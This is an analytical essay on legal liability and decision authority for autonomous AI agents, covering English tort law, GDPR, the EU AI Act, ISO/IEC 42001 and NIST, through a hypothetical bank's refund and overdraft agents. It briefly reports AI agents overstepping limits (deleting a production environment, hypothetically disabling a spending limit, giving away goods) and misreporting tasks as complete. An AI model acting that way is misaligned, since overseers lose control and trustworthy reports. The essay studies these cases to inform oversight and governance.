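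An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, but the UKJT's analysis is that this liability does not extend to AI, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable. An employer could still be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. Mishcon de Reya notes that the UKJT's final statement adds an important qualification about duties that a party cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the system's use.

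In other cases without a relevant contract, a claimant will often have to prove negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a foreseeable loss caused by the breach. The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" weaken the argument that nobody is responsible for what unpredictable machines do. Anyone who lets a language model decide on refunds can foresee that it will misclassify some fees, even though the bank could not have foreseen that its agent would misclassify this customer's fee.

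Reed and colleagues are less confident, citing the legal scholar Selbst's proposal that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. The disagreement may depend partly on how specifically a court describes the error. A mistaken refund is easy to foresee in general terms, but an agent disabling its own spending limit to close a complaint would more plausibly be unforeseeable.

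According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Freshfields adds that the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or not tested enough. In the bank's supply chain, the company that built the complaints agent is therefore a more likely defendant than the company that trained the language model.

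Proving causation may be a greater obstacle to claims than legal principle. The Law Gazette reported a warning from the UKJT that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants have to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. Claimants must usually show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, which an opaque system can make impossible. English courts sometimes relax this test when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm. It may then be enough that a breach "materially contributed to the damage", and the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. This would help a claimant who faces several careless firms, but the claimant would still have to prove the carelessness.

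The original €150 payment differs because the customer gained and the bank lost, so the bank would have to seek compensation from its supplier. The UKJT expects contracts to be the main way to allocate losses within the supply chain, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about such an unpredictable risk. Unless the supplier made such a promise or can be shown to have been careless, the bank probably bears the loss.

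Strict liability for defective products does not require carelessness, but it would not help the bank much either. Freshfields reports that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to apply mainly where AI is part of a physical product, though the Law Commission is reviewing the regime. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further by treating software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as a mistaken refund.

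Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the statute does not impose strict liability.

### Duties to achieve an outcome

Regulators can act even if no customer sues. A July 2026 paper by Reed and colleagues examined the rules for online platforms, data protection and UK financial services, and the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems in general. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, funded the research. The paper proposes extending regulation to AI suppliers, which does not obviously favour Microsoft, but it also suggests that staff at large AI providers, rather than the regulator, might analyse systemic risks.

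The analysis depends on whether the law imposes a duty to take care or a duty to achieve an outcome. If the bank only had to take reasonable care over refunds, thorough tests of the agent might be enough to satisfy the regulator. If it had to ensure that every refund was correct, the €150 payment would be a breach however good the tests were. Platform rules mostly impose duties of care, as do most of the AI Act's obligations on firms that use high-risk systems. Data protection law and UK financial services rules are based on outcomes, so in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant.

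The clearest example is Article 5(2) of the GDPR. It makes the controller, the organisation that decides the purposes and means of processing personal data, responsible for complying with the data protection principles and for showing that it does. Reed and colleagues argue that the controller remains responsible when it uses an autonomous agent, because deciding to use an agent that can choose the means of processing is itself a decision about means. If the bank's agent chose to search a customer's medical payments for clues about her honesty, the bank could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the agent's choice.

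Reed and colleagues support this with decisions by data protection authorities. In their account, the French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held Clearview AI responsible for the automated collection and indexing of more than three billion images of faces, and refused to attribute these acts to the algorithm. These decisions offer only limited support, because Clearview built its software to collect faces, so the authorities did not have to decide who is responsible when a system does something its controller never wanted.

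The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and its attempts to recover money from them caused serious and lasting damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence, reasoning that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on regulatory responsibility for it.

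These duties are less absolute in practice. Regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed published guidance will only have to correct its future conduct. Regulators also mainly require firms to have a suitable governance system, and because such a system can only reduce risk, a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, says it will use stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe, and will give credit to firms that report themselves, though it can use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases.

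Reed and colleagues conclude that the duty in effect becomes one of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. On this reading, a single mistaken €150 refund would probably not lead to a heavy penalty, but a thousand similar refunds that nobody noticed might.

An agent's user may find it hard to benefit from this leniency because little relevant guidance exists. The British data protection regulator's guidance on AI covers only systems that predate generative AI, and the other regulators in the study were still researching or consulting on autonomous AI. Reed and colleagues also describe an unwelcome incentive for firms to monitor their agents very little so that they can plead ignorance. Close monitoring produces evidence of what a firm knew, which several regulators can use against it. The Dutch case suggests that a plea of ignorance may fail,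 but a firm might still take the chance.

### Three assumptions about the regulated firm

Reed and colleagues identify three assumptions in these regimes that autonomous AI undermines.

1. **Firms can assess and control their risks, including those of technology they buy.** The bank depends on what its suppliers know about the agent's failures, and commercial confidentiality may prevent them from sharing it. Even if they do share it, the bank may be unable to change the model.
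2. **People make decisions and carry them out.** Rules can therefore demand "reasonable care" without defining it, because people can recognise competence in one another. A judge can imagine being a complaints clerk but not a language model.
3. **Firms can give reasons for their decisions and explain what went wrong.** A language model will produce a plausible explanation for the €150 refund if the bank asks for one, but it need not correspond to how the model actually reached its decision.

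Few firms ever fully met the first assumption, since banks bought complicated software long before AI agents existed, and autonomy makes the problem worse. The paper's provisional answer to the second assumption is to require an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that experienced complaints staff could give evidence about the agent's decisions. This is workable for a single refund, but less obviously so for an agent that makes a thousand an hour, because no human would be in that situation.

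The loss of reliable explanations matters most for oversight after the event. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators and firms to observe systems while they run, with access to logs and possibly the power to suspend them. They also argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions does not by itself satisfy data protection law, and that the controller must use technical means to restrict what the agent may do. If regulators adopt this view, the bank would have to set the agent's limits and enforce them in software, but the argument does not determine who at the bank may set them.

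### Named managers in British finance

UK financial regulation comes closer than the other regimes to identifying that person. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets outcomes that firms must achieve, and its Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes the staff it covers personally responsible. Individuals can be penalised for breaching its conduct rules. If the bank were British, the FCA could look beyond the firm to a senior manager responsible for complaints.

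The FCA's earlier publications suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, according to Reed and colleagues, but its 2026 Mills Review left the matter to future reform of liability rules. The review also acknowledged that delegation to autonomous AI may prevent the regulator from identifying "a de facto responsible party" and stop responsible individuals from exercising meaningful human control. Although the regime is designed to identify responsible individuals by name, the manager responsible for complaints may have had no part in configuring the agent and no practical means of controlling it, while the people who configured it may work for a supplier.

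The FCA's outsourcing rules partly address the supplier's role. They require a regulated firm to ensure that its service provider discloses developments that could materially affect how well it does the work, and that the firm, its auditors and the regulator can access relevant data. An update that raised the agent's limit from €200 to €500 might well count as such a development. The bank would then learn of the change without necessarily having agreed to it.

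### Clear liability, unstated permission

The bank's liability to the customer and its responsibility as a data controller hardly depend on how the €200 limit came about. This is sensible, since a customer should not have to investigate a bank's internal approvals before relying on what it tells her.

How the limit was set matters more when the bank has to show that it took care. The bank has some evidence of due diligence if its head of complaints considered the risks, chose the figure and recorded her reasons, but very little if it accepted the supplier's figure without looking at it. The law therefore gives firms an indirect reason to authorise their agents deliberately, and critics overstate their case when they claim that it ignores how firms do so.

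But evidence that the bank took care does not prove that it authorised what the agent did. If the bank's risk team tested the agent thoroughly but never asked the complaints committee to approve it, a regulator could reasonably find that the bank had been diligent, even though its own rules did not authorise the refunds. If the committee instead approved the agent after a careless discussion, the refunds would be authorised, but the regulator could find that the bank had not been diligent.

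Some evidence suggests that firms leave even the simpler matter of responsibility unclear. Reed and colleagues report that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reviewed the first year of legally required risk assessments by online services and found that many providers had not clearly identified who was responsible for the process. The finding concerns the people who assess risks rather than those who permit actions, but firms are unlikely to keep better records of a permission that no regulator has asked them to document.

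In a passage that Reed and colleagues quote, the Mills Review argues that both the regulator and customers should be able to find out what an agent did, what resulted, and "on what authority" it acted. For the €150 refund, the bank's payment records would show the action and the result, but there would be a record of the authority only if someone at the bank had decided to make one.

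## What the EU AI Act and the main standards assign

The EU AI Act requires some records, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and the bank's complaints agent is probably not one of them. The classification depends on a system's purpose, not on how much it does without human approval. An agent can therefore have wide powers while its supplier and user have few duties under the Act.

### Which agents count as high-risk

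The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must already assess under EU law, as with many medical devices. The second is when its purpose falls within an area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, critical infrastructure, or access to essential services, including credit. A provider can still treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

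*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents into nine kinds and treats recruitment and clinical agents as high-risk. Agents for customer service, finance and IT operations are high-risk only for certain uses, such as credit decisions or running critical infrastructure. Coding agents, marketing agents and personal assistants usually aren't high-risk. So an agent like Amazon's Kiro, which deleted a production environment, probably wouldn't have been high-risk unless it served as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

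This makes more sense given that the high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A mistaken €150 refund threatens none of these and costs only the bank money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Someone should perhaps have decided whether it could give away goods, but there seems to be little reason for the EU to regulate that decision.

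Some of the Act's duties still apply to such agents. Article 50 generally requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, and according to the law firm Cobalt, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The bank must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Neither duty requires anyone to approve the €200 limit.

It is not always clear which systems count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study was published in March 2023, before the EU adopted the final Act, so the share may be lower now. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer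 would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

Suppose the bank also wants an agent to decide on overdrafts. The agent assesses whether a customer can afford to borrow €500 and, if so, grants the overdraft itself. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list, so this second agent is high-risk.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Duties for Annex III uses, such as the overdraft agent, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component".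 For example, software that only makes a hospital robot's deliveries more efficient does not count as one unless its failure would endanger people.

### What the provider must do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must estimate how serious they are, adopt measures against them, and repeat the process as it learns from the system's use. It must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier of the overdraft agent would have to consider, for instance, whether the agent refuses people from some districts more often than their finances justify.

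The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce "through the development or design" of the system or by supplying adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out many harms that emerge only when an agent interacts with the world in ways its provider did not foresee. The restriction is reasonable, because a provider cannot manage a risk that depends on how a particular bank runs its credit desk, but it means that somebody else has to manage that risk.

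Under Article 9, the provider decides how much risk in the design is tolerable, and normally no regulator has to confirm that decision. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act doesn't require official approval before a system reaches the market, and most providers assess their own conformity. The bank therefore cannot treat the legal sale of the system as permission from a public authority to grant overdrafts by machine.

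Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These records should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. The overdraft agent's log might show that the agent granted €500 at a given moment based on certain account data, but it need not show who set the maximum at €500 or who allowed the agent to lend at all.

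The Act does contain one rule of that kind. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the log must identify the people who verified the results. The rule does not cover other high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider can demonstrate effective oversight only with a continuous record of each proposed action, the person responsible and that person's decision. Such a record would be good evidence that oversight took place, but it goes well beyond what Article 12 requires for an overdraft agent.

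The provider's quality management system, under Article 17, must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. An inspector could ask the supplier who was responsible for testing the overdraft agent and expect a documented answer.

### What the deployer must do

The deployer's duties are lighter. Under Article 26 the bank must use the overdraft agent according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it operates and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the supervisory authority and suspend the use. The bank has to decide which of its staff can order the suspension.

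Article 26 comes closest to addressing authority when it requires the bank to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This is authority to supervise the agent and intervene in its work. The bank could give it to a credit officer who had no part in deciding that software should grant overdrafts, and whether she could use it effectively is a separate problem. Still, the provision rules out an arrangement critics fear, in which the person watching the agent has no right to interfere.

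Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that deployers need not implement the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading seems too narrow. Article 26 obliges deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and it refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A bank that ignored its supplier's instruction to have an officer review every refusal would find it hard to argue that it had complied. Their broader criticism is more convincing. The deployer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, and so may have more control over its behaviour than anyone else, yet the Act requires comparatively little of deployers.

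A bank or other financial institution satisfies the Act's duty to monitor if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so its monitoring responsibilities are partly set outside the Act. A deployer that assesses individuals' creditworthiness must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, as public bodies must for most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance arrangements.

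The bank would therefore have to document more about the overdraft agent than critics of the Act sometimes suggest. But the assessment concerns harm to the people affected, and the bank could complete it without recording who approved the agent. Most private employers that use a recruitment agent do not have to carry out such an assessment.

### When a user becomes a provider

Duties under the Act can move from one firm to another. Article 25, which activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces, lists three ways in which a deployer or another third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

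- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The third could happen at the bank almost by accident. Suppose the bank never buys an overdraft agent, and instead a team leader adds a paragraph to the complaints agent's instructions telling it to assess whether dissatisfied customers qualify for an overdraft. The supplier sold the agent only for handling complaints. By changing the agent's purpose, the bank has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Articles 9 and 12.

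Article 25 depends on what the organisation did with the system, regardless of whether the team leader had the right to do it. This protects customers, since the bank could otherwise avoid its duties by disowning the team leader. But it also lets one employee with access to a text box give the bank a new legal role without a decision by anyone authorised to commit the bank to it. This is perhaps the clearest case in which the Act attaches consequences to effective authority but has no rule about decision authority.

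The amended Article 25 may leave the bank without the original provider's cooperation. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must cooperate with the new one by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

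If the contract for the complaints agent contains such a clause, the bank must show that the agent assesses credit properly but has no right under this provision to the documents that would help it do so. This is fair to a supplier whose customer ignored its warning, but it also gives every supplier a reason to include the clause, whether or not it expects customers to respect it. In practice the clause lets the supplier limit how the agent is used, because a customer who ignores the limit loses the supplier's help.

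### Agents that change after the assessment

Product safety law assumes that a product stays roughly as it was when it was assessed. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. This definition works well when an engineer installs a new version, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent whose behaviour drifts while it runs.

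Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

1. **Adaptation that the provider anticipated.** The overdraft agent chooses among documented tools or looks up the bank's current lending policy. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, there is no modification.
2. **Learning after deployment.** The agent updates its model from the bank's lending results. If the original assessment did not cover such learning, the changes it causes may amount to a substantial modification and require a new assessment.
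3. **Emergent drift.** The agent accumulates memories of past cases, or combines its tools in ways that nobody expected, until it behaves differently from the agent that the provider tested.

The third case is the hardest, partly because no one can say exactly when the change happened. Suppose the overdraft agent keeps notes on customers and after six months treats anyone who once complained as a bad risk. Nobody installed anything, and each note made only a small difference. Article 25 transfers duties to a party when "they make a substantial modification", and it is doubtful that anyone at the bank made this one. The makers of Matthias's lift at least intended it to learn, but the overdraft agent's provider may have seen the notes as a convenience.

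Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, a software change creates a new product if it meets three conditions. The change must alter the product's function or performance in an unanticipated way, it must change the hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then make the product available or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues observe that this test suits firmware updates. But an agent that changes while it stays in service at the same bank does not clearly meet the last condition, however dangerous it becomes.

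Nannini and colleagues propose a way to measure drift in an agent's behaviour. The provider would save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the behaviour originally assessed, and investigate when the difference exceeded a threshold. Without such records, the provider cannot distinguish drift from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no one can lawfully place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift cannot be traced.

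In April 2026 they called this the current legal position, but the high-risk duties did not apply then and still do not. Their conclusion is more persuasive as an account of what the Act will require, because a provider could hardly show that an agent remains accurate and open to oversight if it could not tell whether the agent had changed. But they concede that adequate methods for evaluating such changes do not yet exist for multi-agent systems. On their reading, the Act will exclude some of these systems from high-risk uses, at least for a time.

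Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that better engineering would be enough, because the Act presupposes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles. They note that even the fundamental rights assessment is done only once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change between assessments. The two analyses differ more on the remedy than on the facts. Nannini and colleagues' approach could fit agents into the Act much as it stands if providers learn to detect drift cheaply. Otherwise, regulators will need to monitor agents in use, as Gardhouse and colleagues recommend.

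Drift also weakens permissions. Suppose the bank's credit committee approved the overdraft agent after a month of tests in which it lent cautiously. If the agent later becomes more generous without exceeding €500, it stays within its formal limit but no longer does what the committee thought it was approving. To deal with this, the committee could make its approval conditional on the agent's results or have the approval expire after a fixed period.

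### Standards and voluntary frameworks

Technical standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into detailed ones. Once the EU has cited a harmonised European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

Most of the drafts that Nannini and colleagues consulted in January were still confidential, so their paper describes the drafts' scope but not their wording. They expect the risk management standard to require providers to consider how autonomously a system operates. For an agent, this would mean identifying which actions it takes alone and which require a person. The bank's credit committee would find such a list useful, although the provider, not the committee, would have written it.

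ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate the "responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles". It expressly requires that someone have the authority to ensure that the management system meets the standard and to report on its performance. The organisation decides which other roles are relevant. The bank could therefore obtain a certificate with a well-documented AI committee that had never discussed the €200 limit. An auditor might ask about the limit, but the standard doesn't specifically require anyone to be responsible for an agent's spending power.

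Certification also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues argue that the standards differ in purpose as well as coverage, since ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to the organisation while the planned European standard on quality management deals with risks to people outside it. The international standard is therefore more relevant to the complaints agent, because a mistaken refund is a risk to the bank.

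The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, is voluntary and has no certificate. It recommends that organisations document roles and responsibilities for AI risk, decide whether a system's deployment should proceed, and assign responsibility for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that do not perform as intended. It also recommends that executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The AI Act does not specify which level of a deployer's organisation should hold responsibility.

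NIST wrote the framework before AI agents were common and has since begun work on agents. It published a request for information in January 2026 and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. According to Nannini and colleagues, the subjects of the request included attacks through hidden instructions, governance controls and the management of agents' identities. Identity matters for authority because a payment system cannot apply different limits to the complaints agent and its supervisor if both use the same credentials. But an identity shows only which agent acted, so somebody still has to decide what that agent may do.

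### The five questions applied

The table applies the five authority questions to these instruments. "Answered" means the instrument identifies a party, even if only a firm. "Left to the organisation" means the organisation is expected or allowed to settle the matter. "Silent" means the instrument contains no rule on the point.

| Instrument | Who may permit the action? | Within what limits? | Who can stop it? | Who can change the limits? | Who answers afterwards? |
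|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation, within the provider's stated purpose | Answered: the deployer, through people it chooses | Silent: Article 25 assigns duties after a change, but not the right to make it | Answered: provider and deployer, each for its own duties |
| EU AI Act, most other agents | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent on harm, which other laws cover |
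| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation: top management assigns the roles |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation, which should assign the task | Left to the organisation | Answered: executive leadership, without legal force |

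Some of these entries are matters of judgment. A provider that states a narrow purpose for its system has in one sense answered the question about limits, and a lawyer could argue that Article 26 lets the deployer choose who can stop the system. But none of the four rows identifies who may permit a kind of action or who may change its limits.

### Whether the omission is deliberate

Defenders of these instruments can reply that the drafters left such matters open on purpose. The owner of a shop with three employees can approve an agent herself, while a hospital may need its clinical and IT managers to agree, and a bank has committees for this. A law that named one office for all of them would be wrong for most. Article 26 of the AI Act supports this reply, since it preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when the deployer implements human oversight.

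Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a similar approach in its January 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, although it wrote this framework specifically for agents. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, and that they define the points at which a person must approve an action. It does not prescribe the same limits or approvers for every organisation.

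The reply is convincing against having legislators decide which manager approves refunds. It is weaker against requiring each organisation to make that decision and record who made it, because a rule can require organisations to assign responsibility without specifying who should hold it. ISO/IEC 42001 already does this for the roles that an organisation considers relevant, and British financial regulation does it for senior managers. The AI Act does it for the people who oversee a high-risk system, but not for whoever allows the deployer to use the system.

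A duty to record the decision would add little work for the shop owner. It would matter more at the bank, where a supplier can gain the freedom to organise through a default setting without anyone noticing. Firms might respond by adding a name to a form and changing nothing else. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking the named person to explain the limit and show that she can change it.

Nannini and colleagues believe that the Act already requires something of this kind. They distinguish permission, which blocks disallowed actions, from authority, by which they mean that "the right human exercises informed judgment" before a consequential action. They read Article 14, on human oversight, as requiring infrastructure that determines who in the organisation holds authority over a given action and how closely that person must supervise it. But they acknowledge that the Act requires a person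 to intervene beforehand only where the risk justifies it. A detailed legal duty to allocate authority action by action is also difficult to reconcile with the deployer's freedom to organise its own oversight. Their proposal is better understood as design advice for agents. A bank could follow it for both refunds and overdrafts, even though the Act's high-risk rules apply only to overdrafts.

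## Whether a human overseer can hold authority in practice

Both the AI Act and data protection law rely on a person who can correct the machine. Human oversight means assigning someone to watch an AI system, interpret its outputs, override it and stop it. An organisation can give the overseer these rights in a job description, but her actual authority depends on what she can see, how quickly she has to decide and whether a refusal has any effect. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea".

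### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so at the bank it will apply to the overdraft agent but not to the complaints agent. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

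The provider must also enable the overseer to do five things. Suppose the bank assigns a credit officer to the overdraft agent. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, she must be able to:

1. understand what the agent can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as a sudden rise in refusals from one district;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
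3. interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing what a credit score of 62 means and what it leaves out;
4. decide not to use the agent in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its decision;
5. intervene, or halt the agent in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A safe state for an overdraft agent might mean that new applications wait for a person instead of being refused.

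Having these abilities does not oblige the officer to approve an overdraft before the agent grants it. Article 14 imposes such a requirement only for remote biometric identification, where a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

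Under Article 26(2), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose an overseer who has the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions time. A regulator could read "support" as including enough colleagues for the workload, and could argue that effective oversight requires time to think. But a bank could give a well-trained officer an override button and a thousand cases a day, and its paperwork would look much the same as if she had enough time for each case.

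The provision on automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. The supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the bank sets the officer's targets and caseload. It is also much easier for an inspector to check that the warning exists than to check whether the officer was aware of the bias when she decided a case.

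More detailed rules may help, and one of the draft European standards that Nannini and colleagues consulted covers human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the approach itself ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely independently of people.

### Human intervention under the GDPR

Data protection law gives the customer a separate right. Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an overdraft would probably qualify. The protection does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention,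 express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards.

Human intervention under Article 22 comes after the decision and at the customer's request, whereas an Article 14 overseer works while the system runs. The right to contest a decision would mean little unless the person who responds can change it, but Article 22 does not specify what competence or authority that person needs.

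The word "solely" also gives the bank an incentive to have an employee approve each refusal, because it can then argue that the decision is no longer solely automated and that the customer has no right to human intervention. That argument ought to fail if the employee approves everything she is sent, but the customer would need evidence of this, and the bank holds the records.

Such evidence can be hard to get. The netzpolitik.org news article *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes a case in which six Uber drivers wanted to know how the platform's systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, a competitor facing a similar case, to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. A study for the European Trade Union Institute argues that proposed amendments to the GDPR would make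 such disclosure harder to obtain, because an employer could object that a worker wanted the data for a dispute rather than for data protection.

The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped this change in an early draft of its position, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The Council agreed its final negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start only once the Parliament has agreed its own. For now, the 2016 wording applies.

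### The reviewer's 24 seconds

An overseer has real authority only if she has information, competence, time and the power to refuse. The complaints agent is a good test of these conditions. Article 14 does not cover it, but a bank might well add a reviewer voluntarily. Suppose that after the mistaken €150 refund, the bank removes the agent's daily cap and has an employee approve every payment before it is sent.

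Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,050 payments a day and the reviewer works seven hours without a break, or 25,200 seconds. She has

25,200 ÷ 1,050 = 24 seconds per payment.

To check a payment properly, the reviewer has to read the complaint, open the customer's statement, find the fee in the bank's price list and compare the two. If this takes four minutes, she can check 105 payments a day, or one in ten. The bank would need ten reviewers to check them all, which might defeat the purpose of buying an agent.

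The information on the reviewer's screen may come from the agent itself. A summary such as "fee charged in error, refund €150" repeats the mistake she is supposed to find. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a study in which testers tried to make live agents fail, documented eleven kinds of failure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reports that these failures included agents reporting a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed that it was not. The reviewer therefore needs to see the statement and the price list, not just the agent's summary of them.

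A competent overseer needs to understand both the subject matter and the system's typical errors. An experienced complaints clerk knows which fees the bank may charge, but she may not know which fees the agent tends to misread unless the supplier tells her.

An overseer who reviews payments can refuse one only if the payment system holds the money until she decides. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint placed after a payment "records consent too late". Her authority also depends on how she is managed. If she must write a paragraph to justify every refusal but can approve with one click, or if her manager counts the cases she closes, she has good reasons not to use her right to refuse.

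### Why people agree with the machine

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions may defer to the agent. Shi and DiFranzo cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. A reviewer with 24 seconds per payment is in that position all day. Shi and DiFranzo add that constant requests for approval can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent, so a bank that requires more approvals after each mistake may end up with less scrutiny of each request.

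AI assistance can also make people more confident while they perform worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The participants were writing code rather than supervising an agent, so the result applies to the reviewer only indirectly, but it suggests that her confidence is poor evidence that she is checking well.

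Ghanem also explains mathematically why a second check may add less than it seems to. Let *b* be the probability that the agent makes a mistake in a given case, and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses it. Both depend on how hard the case is. The probability that a mistake gets past both of them is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E stands for the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. People who multiply the two average rates leave out the second term. It is positive when the cases that confuse the agent also confuse the reviewer.

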